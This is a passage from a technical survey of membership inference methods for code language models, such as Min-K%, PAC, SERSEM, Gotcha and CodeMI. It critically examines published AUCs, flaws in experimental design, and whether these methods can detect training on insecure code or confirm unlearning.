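| `name` | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| `)` | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| `:` | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `return` | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| `db` | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| `.` | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| `run` | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `Q` | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| `+` | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| `name` | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| `)` | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The loss falls from 1.32 to 1.04, a change of 0.28. Eight of the fifteen tokens are keywords, brackets or other punctuation. They contribute about a tenth of the original loss and none of the change, so including them in the average makes the change smaller. Min-K% with K at 20 uses only three tokens, `find`, `run` and `Q`. The score rises from −3.38 to −2.68, a change of 0.69.

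Syntax can change how samples rank because its share varies between them. If syntax made up the same share of every sample and were equally predictable everywhere, it would shrink the differences between samples by the same factor and leave their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. But a class full of short accessor methods is mostly syntax and has a low loss even if the model never saw it, and a file of unusual constants has a high loss even if the model was trained on it. Min-K% removes some of this variation, but it bases the whole score on a few tokens.

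### Min-K% and Min-K%++ on code

On 100,000 Java files, Jónsson measured AUCs of 0.693 for Min-K% on StarCoder2-3B and 0.700 on Mellum-4B, a code completion model. Loss had AUCs of 0.652 and 0.643. At a false positive rate of 5%, Min-K% found 21% and 25% of the members. It worked best with K between 1 and 5, well below the 20 that worked best on Wikipedia text, which fits the idea that most tokens in code carry no signal. However, a classifier that used only word counts, with no input from either model, had an AUC of 0.915 on the same files. The members and non-members therefore differed in ways unrelated to training, and the scores may partly reflect those differences.

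Jónsson also tested SURP, a variant that keeps an unlikely token only if the model's prediction at that position had low entropy, meaning the model was confident and wrong. On the full dataset, SURP worked best with this filter off.

*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* applied Min-K% to Python snippets from Stack Overflow and reported AUCs from 0.535 to 0.713 across nine models, with 0.566 for GPT-5. The non-members were altered copies of the members, some with deliberately broken logic and others converted to another language. A model may give broken code a lower probability than the original even if it trained on neither, so these AUCs are weak evidence about membership.

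*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% also tends to classify text made of common words as training data, even if the model was not trained on it. The equivalent in code is a file of standard boilerplate with ordinary names.

Min-K%++ judges each token against the alternatives at the same position. It replaces the log-probability with

zᵢ = (log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

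where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) links it to the curvature of the likelihood around a sample, which training changes at the examples it uses.

The correction can be large. If a token has a probability of 0.01 and the model gives the other 0.99 to a single alternative, z is about −10. If the model instead gives 0.10 to one token and 0.01 to each of ninety others, each of those ninety has a z of only −0.3. Code has many positions where the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, so one odd line break or an unusual spacing habit could dominate the score.

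Min-K%++ requires only one run of the model, but it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* points out that closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide these probabilities.

### SynPrune: leaving out what the syntax dictates

Min-K% avoids most syntax by selecting unlikely tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, remove it by rule. From the Python language reference they compiled 47 conventions, each consisting of a condition and the token that must or probably will follow. An opening bracket leads to a closing one, `for` and a variable lead to `in`, and a function's parameters lead to a colon. Their method, SynPrune, parses the code, drops the tokens that these rules predict and averages the negative log-probability of the set R that remains:

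SPP(x) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over R

In the example, SynPrune would exclude the closing brackets, the colon and the dot, and the change due to training would grow from 0.28 to 0.38. Its rules cover 38.4% of the tokens in the researchers' own test data. SynPrune requires one run of the model and a parser, so the code must parse. Its rules apply only to Python.

Li and colleagues tested SynPrune on four models trained on the Pile, a public text collection: Pythia 2.8B, GPT-Neo 2.7B, StableLM-Alpha 3B and GPT-J 6B. The members were 1,000 Python functions from the Pile, and the non-members were 1,000 functions from repositories created after January 1, 2024. SynPrune's AUC was between 0.594 and 0.631, depending on the model and the ratio of members to non-members. The AUC was between 0.333 and 0.453 for loss, between 0.342 and 0.433 for Min-K%, and between 0.319 and 0.363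 for zlib.

These results don't show a clear win for SynPrune, because a score with an AUC far below 0.5 is still informative but ranks the samples backwards. Reversing the sign of zlib would give AUCs between 0.637 and 0.681, better than SynPrune for every model and ratio.

Length probably explains the reversal. Members average 14 lines and non-members 25. A model predicts the first tokens of a function with little context, so short functions tend to have a higher average loss, and most of the short functions in this data are members. The effect is stronger for zlib because its score also rises with length.

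SynPrune may have scored above 0.5 for the same reason. The paper's decision rule labels a function a member if its SPP is above the threshold, so it treats a high loss as evidence of membership, the opposite of the usual rule. If the experiments followed this rule, SynPrune may beat loss mostly because its sign is reversed. With equal numbers of members and non-members, loss with its sign reversed would average 0.603 across the four models, and SynPrune averages 0.605.

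The errors also fit this explanation. At the chosen thresholds, SynPrune missed at most 19% of the members with up to 55 tokens, but between 66% and 87% of the longer ones. A test that only detected short functions would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues also removed each category of rules in turn, which lowered the AUC by 0.001 to 0.071. The rules therefore affect the score, but this experiment doesn't establish whether they improve its ability to detect membership. Leaving out forced tokens is still a sensible idea, but it needs to be tested on members and non-members of equal length.

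### PAC and AST-PAC: comparing code with altered copies

Polarized Augment Calibration (PAC) allows for a sample's difficulty by altering the sample itself. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs*, make five copies of a text and swap random pairs of tokens in each, with a number of swaps equal to 30% of the text's length. For the original and each copy they compute a "polarized distance", the gap between the tokens the model finds easiest and those it finds hardest:

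L(x) = (mean log-probability of the likeliest 5% of tokens) − (mean log-probability of the least likely 30%)

PAC(x) = (average L of the five copies) − L(x)

The copies contain the same tokens as the original, so the comparison corrects for vocabulary that is easy to predict. If the model memorised the original, even the least likely tokens in it should have unusually high probabilities, and the swaps should lower the probabilities more than they would in code the model had not memorised.

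Suppose the likeliest tokens have a log-probability near 0 in every version, and the least likely average −3 in a member, −4 in a non-member and −9 in the altered copies of both. L is then 3 for the member, 4 for the non-member and 9 for the copies, so PAC is 6 for the member and 5 for the non-member. Ye and colleagues print the subtraction in the reverse order but still treat high scores as a sign of membership. Their formula would give −6 for the member and −5 for the non-member, so their rule would pick the non-member. Their program probably uses the opposite sign, since their reported AUCs are above 0.5.

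PAC runs the model six times per sample, once on the original and five times on the copies. It also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial interfaces do not show. Ye and colleagues found a way to recover these probabilities from interfaces that return only the top few tokens but let users adjust the odds of any token. A tester raises the odds of the wanted token until it appears in the list, then infers its original probability from the size of the adjustment. This takes several queries per token, so a long file needs thousands.

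On prose, PAC averaged 0.657 on the Wikipedia benchmark and 0.621 on posts without code from the question site Stack Exchange, compared with 0.629 and 0.593 for Min-K%. Using only the least likely tokens instead of the full polarized distance reduced performance by just 2.1% and 0.7%, so the most likely tokens contribute little.

Koohestani and colleagues, whose paper extends *An Exploratory Study Into Polarized Augment Calibration for Membership Inference*, tested PAC on Java files. The table gives the AUCs for distinguishing exact members from non-members.

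| Model | Loss | PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Mellum-4B | 0.629 | 0.712 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.634 | 0.678 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.622 | 0.662 |
| SmolLM3-3B (a general-purpose model) | 0.572 | 0.579 |

PAC clearly outperformed loss on the three code models. SmolLM3's low figures may partly reflect incorrect labels, because its training data is only partly known and may include some of the supposed non-members.

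The kind of file mattered as much as the choice of score. Both scores worked better on small to medium files, on code with a simple structure, and on files with many names and comments. On StarCoder2, PAC's AUC was 0.641 for files in the second-highest band for share of letters and digits, and 0.721 for files in the highest band. On large files, PAC still had an AUC of 0.630 for the same model, while the AUC for loss fell to 0.522.

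Koohestani and colleagues suspected that PAC's losses on long files came from the copies. Randomly swapping tokens in a program almost always breaks its syntax, and a model will find broken code unlikely whether or not it trained on the original. Their variant, AST-PAC, makes the swaps through the abstract syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser extracts from code. It works as follows:

1. Parse the file and group its parts by kind, such as literals, variable declarations and top-level statements.
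2. Discard any kind that occurs only once.
3. Swap pairs of the same kind, aiming to change about 30% of the eligible parts.
4. Compute the PAC score with these copies.

A number can therefore change places with another number, but not with a bracket. Computing the score still takes six runs of the model, plus parsing.

Koohestani and colleagues report AST-PAC's results by type of file and give no overall AUC. AST-PAC improved as files grew larger and more complex, while ordinary PAC declined. It did worse than PAC on code rich in names and comments, because its swaps leave many of those words in place. AST-PAC also changed small files too little. If a file has no two parts of the same kind, the program returns it unaltered, and the score is zero for members and non-members alike.

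### SERSEM: weighting tokens by type

The name SERSEM stands for "Selective Entropy-Weighted Scoring for Membership Inference", but its weights do not come from measured entropy. Dikici, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *SERSEM*, assign them by type of token:

| Type of token | Weight |
|---|---|
| Syntax, operators, keywords and short auxiliary variables | 0.1 |
| Ordinary names | 1 |
| Names of ten characters or more | 3 |
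| Strings and formatting errors | 5 |
| Comments, names not in an English dictionary, and markers such as TODO | 10 |

The idea is that a model can predict correct syntax in any file, but can predict a programmer's private remark or misspelling only if it saw that file. For each token, SERSEM measures how far the model's raw output for the correct token stands above the average for the vocabulary, in standard deviations, and converts the result to a value vᵢ between 0 and 1. The output part of the score is a weighted average:

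s(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

SERSEM's second part uses the model's internal activations. Dikici and colleagues average the activations in each layer, once with the weights and once without, and train small neural networks to tell members from non-members. They combine the networks for the five best layers. The method runs the model only once per sample, but it requires access to the model's internals and thousands of files whose membership is already known.

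SERSEM reached an AUC of 0.791 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.787 on StarCoder2-7B, with 25,000 files for training and another 25,000 for testing. On StarCoder2-3B, it did best on Ruby (0.816), Go (0.812) and Python (0.807), and worse on Java (0.774) and Rust (0.740). Dikici and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter form of Java and Rust, which leaves programmers less room for personal habits.

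The next table compares results for StarCoder2-3B across three studies.

| Study and data | Loss | Min-K% | PAC | SERSEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jónsson, Java | 0.652 | 0.693 | – | – |
| Koohestani and colleagues, Java | 0.622 | – | 0.662 | – |
| Dikici and colleagues, five languages | 0.588 | 0.593 | 0.471 | 0.791 |

Every row uses the same model and loss formula, but the AUC of loss varies by 0.064 across the rows, more than the gain from Min-K% or PAC within any one study. PAC falls below chance in the third row, although *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) lists its result as 0.563 in the final test of the competition that supplied those files. A tester therefore cannot take a published AUC as the expected performance on a new collection of insecure code.

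SERSEM's lead is much larger than this variation, but its source is unclear. Dikici and colleagues did not test the token weights without the trained networks, so the weights' contribution is unknown. The networks may also have learned differences between the two groups of files that are unrelated to training. The organisers had kept only files that a word-counting classifier misclassified, but when Jónsson tried a similar filter on Java files, a new word-counting classifier trained on the remaining files still reached an AUC of 0.874.

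### What the scores do with the tokens of a flaw

All these studies tested whether a model was trained on a whole file or function. None measured how the few tokens that make code insecure affect the scores, so the predictions here are inferred from the formulas.

In the example, the flaw comes down to one token. A safe version would be `db.run(Q, name)`, with a placeholder in `Q` and a comma where the flawed version has a plus sign. In the invented table, `+` has a probability of 0.12, which makes it the sixth least likely token of the fifteen. The scores would treat it as follows:

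- Loss and the reference ratio include `+` as one token in fifteen. The zlib score dilutes it in the same way.
- Min-K% discards it. With K at 20 it keeps three other tokens, and with K at 5 it keeps only `find`, so the score would depend entirely on the function's name.
- PAC also discards it, because the least likely 30% amounts to four or five tokens.
- SynPrune keeps it, since no rule of Python grammar requires a plus sign there. With four forced tokens gone, it counts for one token in eleven.
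- SERSEM keeps it but gives it a weight of 0.1. If all six names in the function have a weight of 1, `+` accounts for about 1.4% of the output score. A ten-token comment above the function would reduce that to less than 0.1%.

For Min-K% and PAC, the outcome depends on how unusual the flaw is. If the model gave a comma a high probability and `+` a probability of 0.01, `+` would be the least likely token in the function and both scores would include it. Training on the flawed version would then raise both scores, but only until `+` became likely enough to drop out of the selected group. These scores are therefore more sensitive to unusual flaws than to common ones. Min-K%++ is even more sensitive to unusual flaws, because an unlikely token affects it most where the model gave another token a high probability.

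Other flaws would fare differently. The next table assumes Python code and ordinary probabilities.

| Flaw | Tokens responsible | Min-K% and PAC | SynPrune | SERSEM weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password written into the code | The text of the string | Probably keep most of them | Keeps them | 5 |
| Certificate check switched off | `verify=False` | May keep `verify`, probably discard `False` | Keeps them | 1 for `verify`, 0.1 for the rest |
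| Errors silently ignored | `except: pass` | Probably discard them | Drops `except`, keeps `pass` | 0.1 |
| Missing length check | None | Nothing to keep | Nothing to keep | None |

Nearly all the scores are suitable for detecting a hard-coded password, because a model could hardly predict such a rare string without having seen it. The other flaws consist of common tokens in the wrong place or missing tokens. SERSEM is the least suitable score for these flaws because it gives most weight to comments, strings and odd names, which a flawed function and its repaired version usually share.

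PAC is also unlikely to distinguish the flawed version of a whole file from the fixed one. On StarCoder2-3B, Koohestani and colleagues measured nearly equal AUCs for near-duplicates of training files (0.661) and exact copies (0.662).

Scoring only a small region around the flaw would avoid some of this dilution but would leave less evidence. Shi and colleagues found that AUCs on Wikipedia text rose as passages lengthened from 32 to 256 tokens, and Katzy and colleagues report that one competing team's scores got worse when it cut files to their first 200 or 300 tokens. AST-PAC may not work at all on a fragment as short as the example, which doesn't have two literals or two declarations to swap.

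A tester can instead use these ideas inside the paired comparison of flawed and fixed code, where the flawed tokens stay in the score by design. Min-K%++ fits most naturally when the two versions differ in one token. Both tokens follow the same context, so they have the same μ and σ, and the difference between their z-values is

z_flawed − z_fixed = (log p(flawed) − log p(fixed)) / σ

This score divides the plain log-probability comparison by the spread of the model's predictions at that position. This might make pairs from different places in the code more comparable, but the score still relies on only one token per function and needs the full set of next-token probabilities.

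## Classifiers trained on the model's outputs

Loss, Min-K% and PAC are formulas that somebody fixed in advance. A tester can instead train a classifier to find whatever differences exist between a model's output on members and its output on non-members. The classifier needs known examples of both, and someone testing another company's model often has none. A shadow model gets round this problem because the tester chooses its training data. The usual procedure is as follows:

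1. Collect code that resembles the target model's training data and split it in two.
2. Train the shadow model on one half. Those samples are its members, and the other half are its non-members.
3. Give the shadow model the beginning of each sample and record its output.
4. Convert each output into features, such as how closely it matches the real continuation.
5. Train a classifier to separate members from non-members using these features.
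6. Prompt the target model with the code in question, compute the same features and apply the classifier.

The last step works only if membership affects the target's output much as it affects the shadow model's. That is likely when both are copies of one model fine-tuned on similar files, but an outside auditor can rarely arrange this. The AUC of such an attack means little unless the reader knows what counted as a member and whether the tester had some of the target's training data.

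### Gotcha

The main experiment in *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!*, which first appeared in 2023, targeted CodeGPT, a small code completion model with the same architecture as GPT-2. The researchers fine-tuned it on 12,934 Java files, which became the members, and took the non-members from the test split of the same collection. The roughly 1.6 million other Java methods in CodeGPT's original training data did not count as members. The shadow model was another copy of CodeGPT, fine-tuned on 20% of the target's fine-tuning files, so the tester had the target's architecture, its starting weights and part of its fine-tuning data.

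Gotcha's classifier uses the input given to the model, the completion the model wrote, and the true continuation. CodeBERT, a model of code, converts each of the three into a vector of 768 numbers, and a small neural network classifies the combined 2,304. On files the tester had not used to train the classifier, Gotcha found 95% of the members and wrongly flagged 10% of the non-members, with an AUC of 0.98. Perplexity had an AUC of only 0.58 on the same model.

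The researchers also removed each piece in turn:

| Classifier uses | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pieces | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Input and completion | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Completion and true continuation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Input and true continuation | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The last row is a control. Without the completion, the classifier has no information from the target, so it can only be using differences between the two sets of files. It still caught 65% of the members at a false positive rate of 27%, which suggests the sets were not perfectly matched. Most of Gotcha's success depends on the completion. However, the true continuation matters least of the three. This is odd if the classifier detects memorised code, because the most obvious sign of memorisation is a completion that matches the original.

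Another result is hard to explain by memorisation. The researchers ran 240 combinations of target model, shadow model, number of training passes and share of known data. The choice of shadow model, alone and in combination with the share of known data, explained 96% of the variation in the true positive rate. The target model explained 0.10% and the number of passes 0.04%. A model usually remembers a file better after ten passes than after one, so if the test measured memorisation, the true positive rate should have risen with the number of passes.

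Gotcha's performance also depended on how the target generated its completions. By default, CodeGPT uses beam search, which follows several candidate completions and returns the most probable. When the researchers switched to sampling from the k most likely tokens, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.59, although the weights were the same and the completions were about as accurate at ordinary temperatures. It stayed at 0.59 at every setting they tried, even at a temperature of 0.1, where sampling nearly always picks the most likely token. If the classifier had learned only from beam-search output, it may have failed because sampled output was unfamiliar. Retraining it on sampled completions might recover some of the loss.

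Gotcha performed much worse in later tests on larger models. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* applied it to a fine-tuned Code Llama 7B, again with 20% of the target's training data, and reported AUCs of 0.58 and 0.56 on two sets of programming problems. At the chosen threshold, Gotcha flagged non-members slightly more often than members. The researchers, who were introducing a rival method, suggest that the shadow model overfitted its small training set and did not behave like the target.

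Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, tested Gotcha with no data shared between the target and shadow models. They divided each of eight programming benchmarks into quarters, using one each for the target's members, the target's non-members, the shadow model's members and the shadow model's non-members. The models had to write programs from a description instead of completing existing code, so this was not an exact repeat of the original experiment.

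| Target | Shadow model | Target's training data known to the tester | Gotcha's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | Same model | 20% | 0.98 |
| CodeGPT | Same model | 10% | 0.89 |
| Code Llama 7B | Small known subset used for training | 20% | 0.56–0.58 |
| Four models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters | Same model | None | 0.64–0.84 |
| The same four | A different model | None | 0.57–0.71 |

The figures of 0.64 to 0.84 weight each benchmark equally, and the smallest benchmarks raise them. On Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, Gotcha had an AUC of 0.98 on a benchmark with 70 tasks, which leaves about 17 members. On the two largest benchmarks, which together contain 70% of the tasks, its AUCs were 0.74 and 0.77. The 0.98 reported originally should be read as a result for one small model under favourable conditions.

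Zhao and colleagues propose a stronger attack, CGMIA, which combines CodeBERT's vectors with similarity measures, perplexity and whether the generated program passes its tests. Its average AUC was 0.89 to 0.95 with a matching shadow model and 0.81 to 0.87 with a different one. On StarCoder-3B it dropped to 0.73, even with a matching shadow model. They had first searched StarCoder-3B's original training corpus and found no sign of the benchmarks. For the other four models, they could not rule out that some supposed non-members were already in the original training data.

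CGMIA's test results would be of little use for insecure code. A function that builds a query by joining strings returns the right user for any ordinary name, so it passes the same functional tests as the fixed version.

None of these experiments selected code for its security flaws, although Gotcha mentions insecure training data as one reason to study membership. Gotcha could be adapted by ending the input just before the flaw. For `return db.run(Q + name)`, the tester would end the input after `db.run(` and compare the model's completion with both the flawed and the fixed continuation. Completions in the original experiment averaged about six tokens, which is enough for this flaw but not for many others. The experiment also did not test long hard-coded passwords, because its dataset had replaced every string of more than 15 characters with an empty one. Gotcha has no published error rate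 for insecure code, which matters if a developer uses it to choose code for unlearning.

### CodeMI

*Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (Wan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses different features. At each position, its method, CodeMI, records the true next token's rank among the model's predictions, so a token that was the model's third choice has a rank of 3. CodeMI groups each sample's ranks into a histogram, which a neural network classifies. CodeMI uses ranks because completion tools often show an ordered list of suggestions without their probabilities. The lists still have to be long, since a list of five cannot distinguish a rank of 6 from a rank of 6,000.

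CodeMI did well on CodeGPT and on an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a sequence one token at a time. It did poorly on the two larger models. The table gives the better of its results with two types of shadow model.

| Target | CodeMI's AUC | Perplexity's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.902 | 0.776 |
| CodeGPT | 0.804 | 0.717 |
| CodeGen-2B | 0.656 | 0.661 |
| StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) | 0.590 | 0.388 |

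The meaning of "member" changes from row to row. The LSTM has the cleanest comparison, because its members and non-members were all Python files from one dataset, Py150, with 24,000 in each group. For CodeGPT, the members were Py150 files used in fine-tuning, but the non-members came from repositories created in 2023 or later. For CodeGen and StarCoder, which were tested as released, the members came from their original training data and the non-members from the same recent repositories. In the last three rows, a classifier could therefore score higher by distinguishing old code from new.

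StarCoder's results suggest that the two groups differed in some such way. Perplexity tended to rank non-members as more likely to be members than the actual members. With its sign reversed, it would have an AUC of 0.612, higher than CodeMI's. On CodeGen, the shadow model with the higher AUC led the classifier to label almost every sample a member. The classifier identified 98% of the members, but only 52% of the samples it labeled as members were correct, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing with groups of equal size.

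Wan and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to overfitting. The LSTM predicted 70.7% of tokens correctly in its training files and 54.0% in unseen files, a large gap that a classifier can use. CodeGPT's figures were 76.7% and 74.0%. Larger models usually train on each file only once or a few times, which leaves an even smaller gap. Zhao and colleagues later measured average AUCs of 0.59 to 0.65 for CodeMI on their four models, which fits this explanation.

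It is unclear whether the shadow models shared any training data with the targets. Wan and colleagues write in one place that they did not completely avoid an overlap, and in another that the datasets for the LSTM and CodeGPT did not overlap. If the second account is right, the tester had none of the target's training files, which makes CodeMI's result on the LSTM more impressive than it seems when compared with Gotcha's 0.98.

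CodeMI gets much of its information from rare tokens. The LSTM ranked the name `StringIO` first in a file from its training data, but 114th and 6th in a file it had not trained on. CodeMI reached an accuracy of 0.814 on the LSTM by querying it at only the 20 rarest tokens in each sample. With randomly chosen positions, it needed 160 queries to reach 0.820.

This makes CodeMI poorly suited to flaws that consist of common or missing tokens. The histogram also discards the order of the ranks, so it can't show which line made a sample look like training data. A long function and its repaired version would have almost the same histogram.

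### AdvPrompt-MIA

AdvPrompt-MIA, which researchers introduced in November 2025, does without a shadow model. It assumes that a completion the model has memorised will survive small changes to the code before it, while a completion the model works out afresh is more likely to change. The method edits the input in five ways:

- It adds a branch that can never run.
- It adds a variable that the program never uses.
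- It renames a variable or function.
- It adds a debugging message.
- It adds a loop that never runs.

These edits leave the program's calculations unchanged, though a debugging message does add to what the program prints. AdvPrompt-MIA makes 11 altered copies of each input and asks the target to complete all of them and the original. It then compares each of the 12 completions with the true continuation, using the similarity of their CodeBERT vectors. The 12 similarities, their mean and their standard deviation give 14 features. Another 13 describe how the perplexity of the completion changes under the edits:

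PPL′ᵢ = (PPLᵢ − PPL₀) / PPL₀

where PPL₀ is the perplexity of the completion for the original input and PPLᵢ that for altered copy i. There are 11 such values, plus their mean and standard deviation. A neural network classifies the resulting 27 numbers. The researchers describe the access they need as black-box, but if the perplexities come from the target, the tester also needs its token probabilities.

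For the database function, a tester might insert `while False: pass` before the last line or rename `name` to `name_4080`, and see whether the model still joins the name to the query. After renaming, a correct completion must use the new name, so it differs slightly from the original text. This difference affects vector similarity less than an exact comparison.

The researchers fine-tuned each target on solutions to programming problems, and these solutions were the members. The APPS set had 5,000 members and 3,765 non-members, and the HumanEval set had 82 of each. The tester knew 20% of the members and trained the classifier on the target's output for them. Without a shadow model, the tester therefore still needed some of the target's training data, and arguably needed it more, because the classifier relied on confirmed members from the model under test.

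| Target | AUC on HumanEval | AUC on APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Deepseek-Coder 7B | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| WizardCoder 7B | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The AUC on Code Llama fell from 0.95 to 0.79 when only 5% of the APPS members were known. A classifier trained on APPS and tested on HumanEval had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.95, but one trained on HumanEval and tested on APPS had an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78. A tester who knows some of a model's training data can therefore use it to test for data of another kind, provided the known part is large and varied. In both cases, though, the target model had been trained on the known and the tested members by the same kind of fine-tuning.

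The standard deviation of the similarities was the most useful feature, as expected from the idea of stability. Among the edits, the loop that never runs helped most. Putting more elaborate code inside it lowered performance on Code Llama and raised it on WizardCoder, so the best set of edits seems to depend on the model.

The HumanEval figures deserve some caution. The researchers grouped eight examples into each training update, so five passes over 82 problems amount to only about 50 updates, and for the 7B models they trained only a small set of added weights. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.48 on the fine-tuned Code Llama, no better than guessing. It would be surprising if so little training left no trace in perplexity but made completions stable enough for an AUC of 0.97. The researchers had also tuned the classifier's design on HumanEval, and they had at most 66 members and 66 non-members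 left for evaluation. The APPS results rest on far more data, but the members came from its training half and the non-members from its test half, so any difference between the halves could help the classifier.

Stability, like low loss, is weak evidence of training when the flaw is common, because a model may keep joining strings even if it never trained on this function. A tester could measure the stability of the flawed and fixed continuations separately and compare both with control pairs. Nobody appears to have tried this with AdvPrompt-MIA.

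### Attacks on vulnerability prediction models

Vulnerability prediction models train on code selected for its flaws, with each function labelled insecure or safe. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (December 2025) tested three such models: a bidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional GRU (a similar but simpler network) and a fine-tuned CodeBERT.

The researchers combined 20,000 synthetic C and C++ functions from a US government test collection with 2,000 real ones from the NVD. They gave the target and shadow models separate halves of this data and trained each model on part of its half. The functions used for training were the members, and the rest were non-members. The tester therefore had none of the target's training data, a stricter condition than in the Gotcha and AdvPrompt-MIA experiments. However, the shadow model had the same architecture as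 the target and similar data.

A prediction model outputs two logits, raw scores for "insecure" and "safe" that it converts into probabilities. Its confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, and its loss measures how little probability it assigned to the correct label. The researchers trained attack classifiers on different combinations of these outputs, sometimes adding embeddings, the model's internal vector for the function.

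| Outputs used | AUC across the three targets |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.48–0.52 |
| Logits | 0.48–0.51 |
| Loss | 0.47–0.78 |
| Logits and confidence | 0.48–0.52 |
| Embeddings and logits | 0.48–0.52 |
| Logits and loss | 0.99–1.00 |
| Embeddings, logits and loss | 0.98–1.00 |

Every combination that included both logits and loss separated members from non-members almost perfectly, and no other combination did nearly as well. The researchers attribute this to interactions between weak signals that a neural network can find but a simple comparison cannot.

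That explanation is difficult to accept, because the loss contains almost no information that the logits lack. With two labels, it is

loss = log(1 + e^(z_wrong − z_right))

where z_right is the logit for the correct label and z_wrong the logit for the other. Someone who has both logits needs only the correct label to calculate the loss. The researchers report that the models were highly accurate, so the larger logit nearly always reveals the label too. Adding the loss should change little, yet it raised the AUC from about 0.5 to nearly 1.

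The reported losses are also implausible. The median losses were about 5.9 for the GRU and 6.7 for CodeBERT, whereas a model that guesses between two labels has a loss of 0.69 and an accurate model should usually be well below that. A loss of 5.9 means the model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.3%, so a model with that median would be wrong on most functions. The researchers may have calculated or scaled the loss differently from their definition, and that difference could itself have carried information about membership. Until someone repeats the experiment, the near-perfect AUCs are weak evidence that prediction models leak this much.

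### How NMID lowers the score without removing any data

The same study proposes a defence called NMID (Noise-based Membership Inference Defense), which changes the model's outputs after they are calculated. It can set the largest logit to zero, limit extreme losses, and add normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, 5 or 10. The model picks its label before these changes, so users still get the same label for each function, but the scores become much less informative.

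The researchers tested NMID on CodeBERT against an attack that used logits, loss and confidence. Limiting the losses only reduced the attack's AUC from 0.995 to 0.946. An older defence, MemGuard, which adjusts the outputs to mislead a membership classifier, reduced it to 0.777. With the strongest noise on both logits and loss, the attack's AUC fell to 0.623 and its accuracy to 58%.

Adding noise to the outputs doesn't change the model's weights, so every function in the training data still has as much influence on them as before. If a developer claimed to have unlearned those functions and gave an auditor access only to the noisy interface, the auditor could mistake the fall from 0.995 to 0.623 for successful unlearning. Anyone with the weights could switch the noise off. Even without the weights, an attacker might be able to average out the noise if the system draws it afresh for each query.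 Submitting the same function 100 times and averaging the answers would cut the noise's standard deviation from 10 to 1.

Gotcha's score fell from 0.98 to 0.59 when the decoding method changed, which shows that the problem also affects models that write code. An auditor needs the raw outputs, preferably from running the weights directly, and must use the same settings before and after unlearning.

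The attack results on prediction models, however, do not transfer directly to code models. A prediction model makes one prediction for a whole function, and an attacker who has the function's label can compare the two. A code model gives a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens at every position, and no part of its output corresponds to the label "insecure". The prediction models also made up to 100 training passes over a few thousand functions, many of them built from templates, whereas a large code model may process a given file once among millions. CodeMI's weak results on CodeGen and StarCoder are a better guide to what a tester can expect from attacks on code models.

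Membership also means different things in the two kinds of model. CodeBERT had trained on a large amount of public code before the researchers fine-tuned it, and a function used only in that earlier stage would count as a non-member in their experiment. If the database function was in a prediction model's training set, the developer had probably labelled it insecure so that the model would learn to flag similar code, whereas in a code model's training set it would have been an example to imitate.

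## How far a positive result can be trusted

A positive result means little without the test's false positive rate, and the estimate of that rate depends on which known members and non-members the tester used. Studies of models with public training data show that a poor choice can make the estimate misleading.

### Tests that separate old code from new

The most common error is comparing members and non-members that differ in date or style. A test can then separate the two groups without detecting any effect of training.

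*Are AI Coders Snitches?* compared nine detectors on eight code models with 1.1 to 33 billion parameters. The researchers took members from two documented training corpora, and non-members from popular repositories and commits dating from 2024 onwards, partly by looking for functions that call newly introduced APIs. They used 1,600 members and 1,600 non-members in each of Python, Java and C++.

On Python, eight of the nine detectors had average AUCs between 0.51 and 0.61. CodeMI was lowest at 0.511, AdvPrompt-MIA reached 0.565, and plain perplexity was the highest of the eight at 0.612. The ninth, ReCaLL, averaged 0.796. It places known non-member code in front of a sample and measures how much the sample's log-probability changes. At a false positive rate of 5%, ReCaLL detected 28% of the members, perplexity 11%, and CodeMI none. ReCaLL also had the highest AUCs on StarCoder2-7B in Java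 (0.842) and C++ (0.857).

ReCaLL's lead may reflect the age of the code more than whether the model was trained on it. The researchers drew its 12 prefixes from the same recent code as the non-members. Some sequences of four or more tokens in the prefixes also occurred in other non-members, but none occurred in the members. A recent prefix can therefore make another recent function easier to predict. Prefixes from different repositories worked just as well, but those repositories were also recent.

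The researchers then kept the same models and 600 of the members, and changed only the age of the non-members. The table gives average AUCs.

| Source of the non-members | Perplexity | Min-K% (K = 30) | Reference model | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
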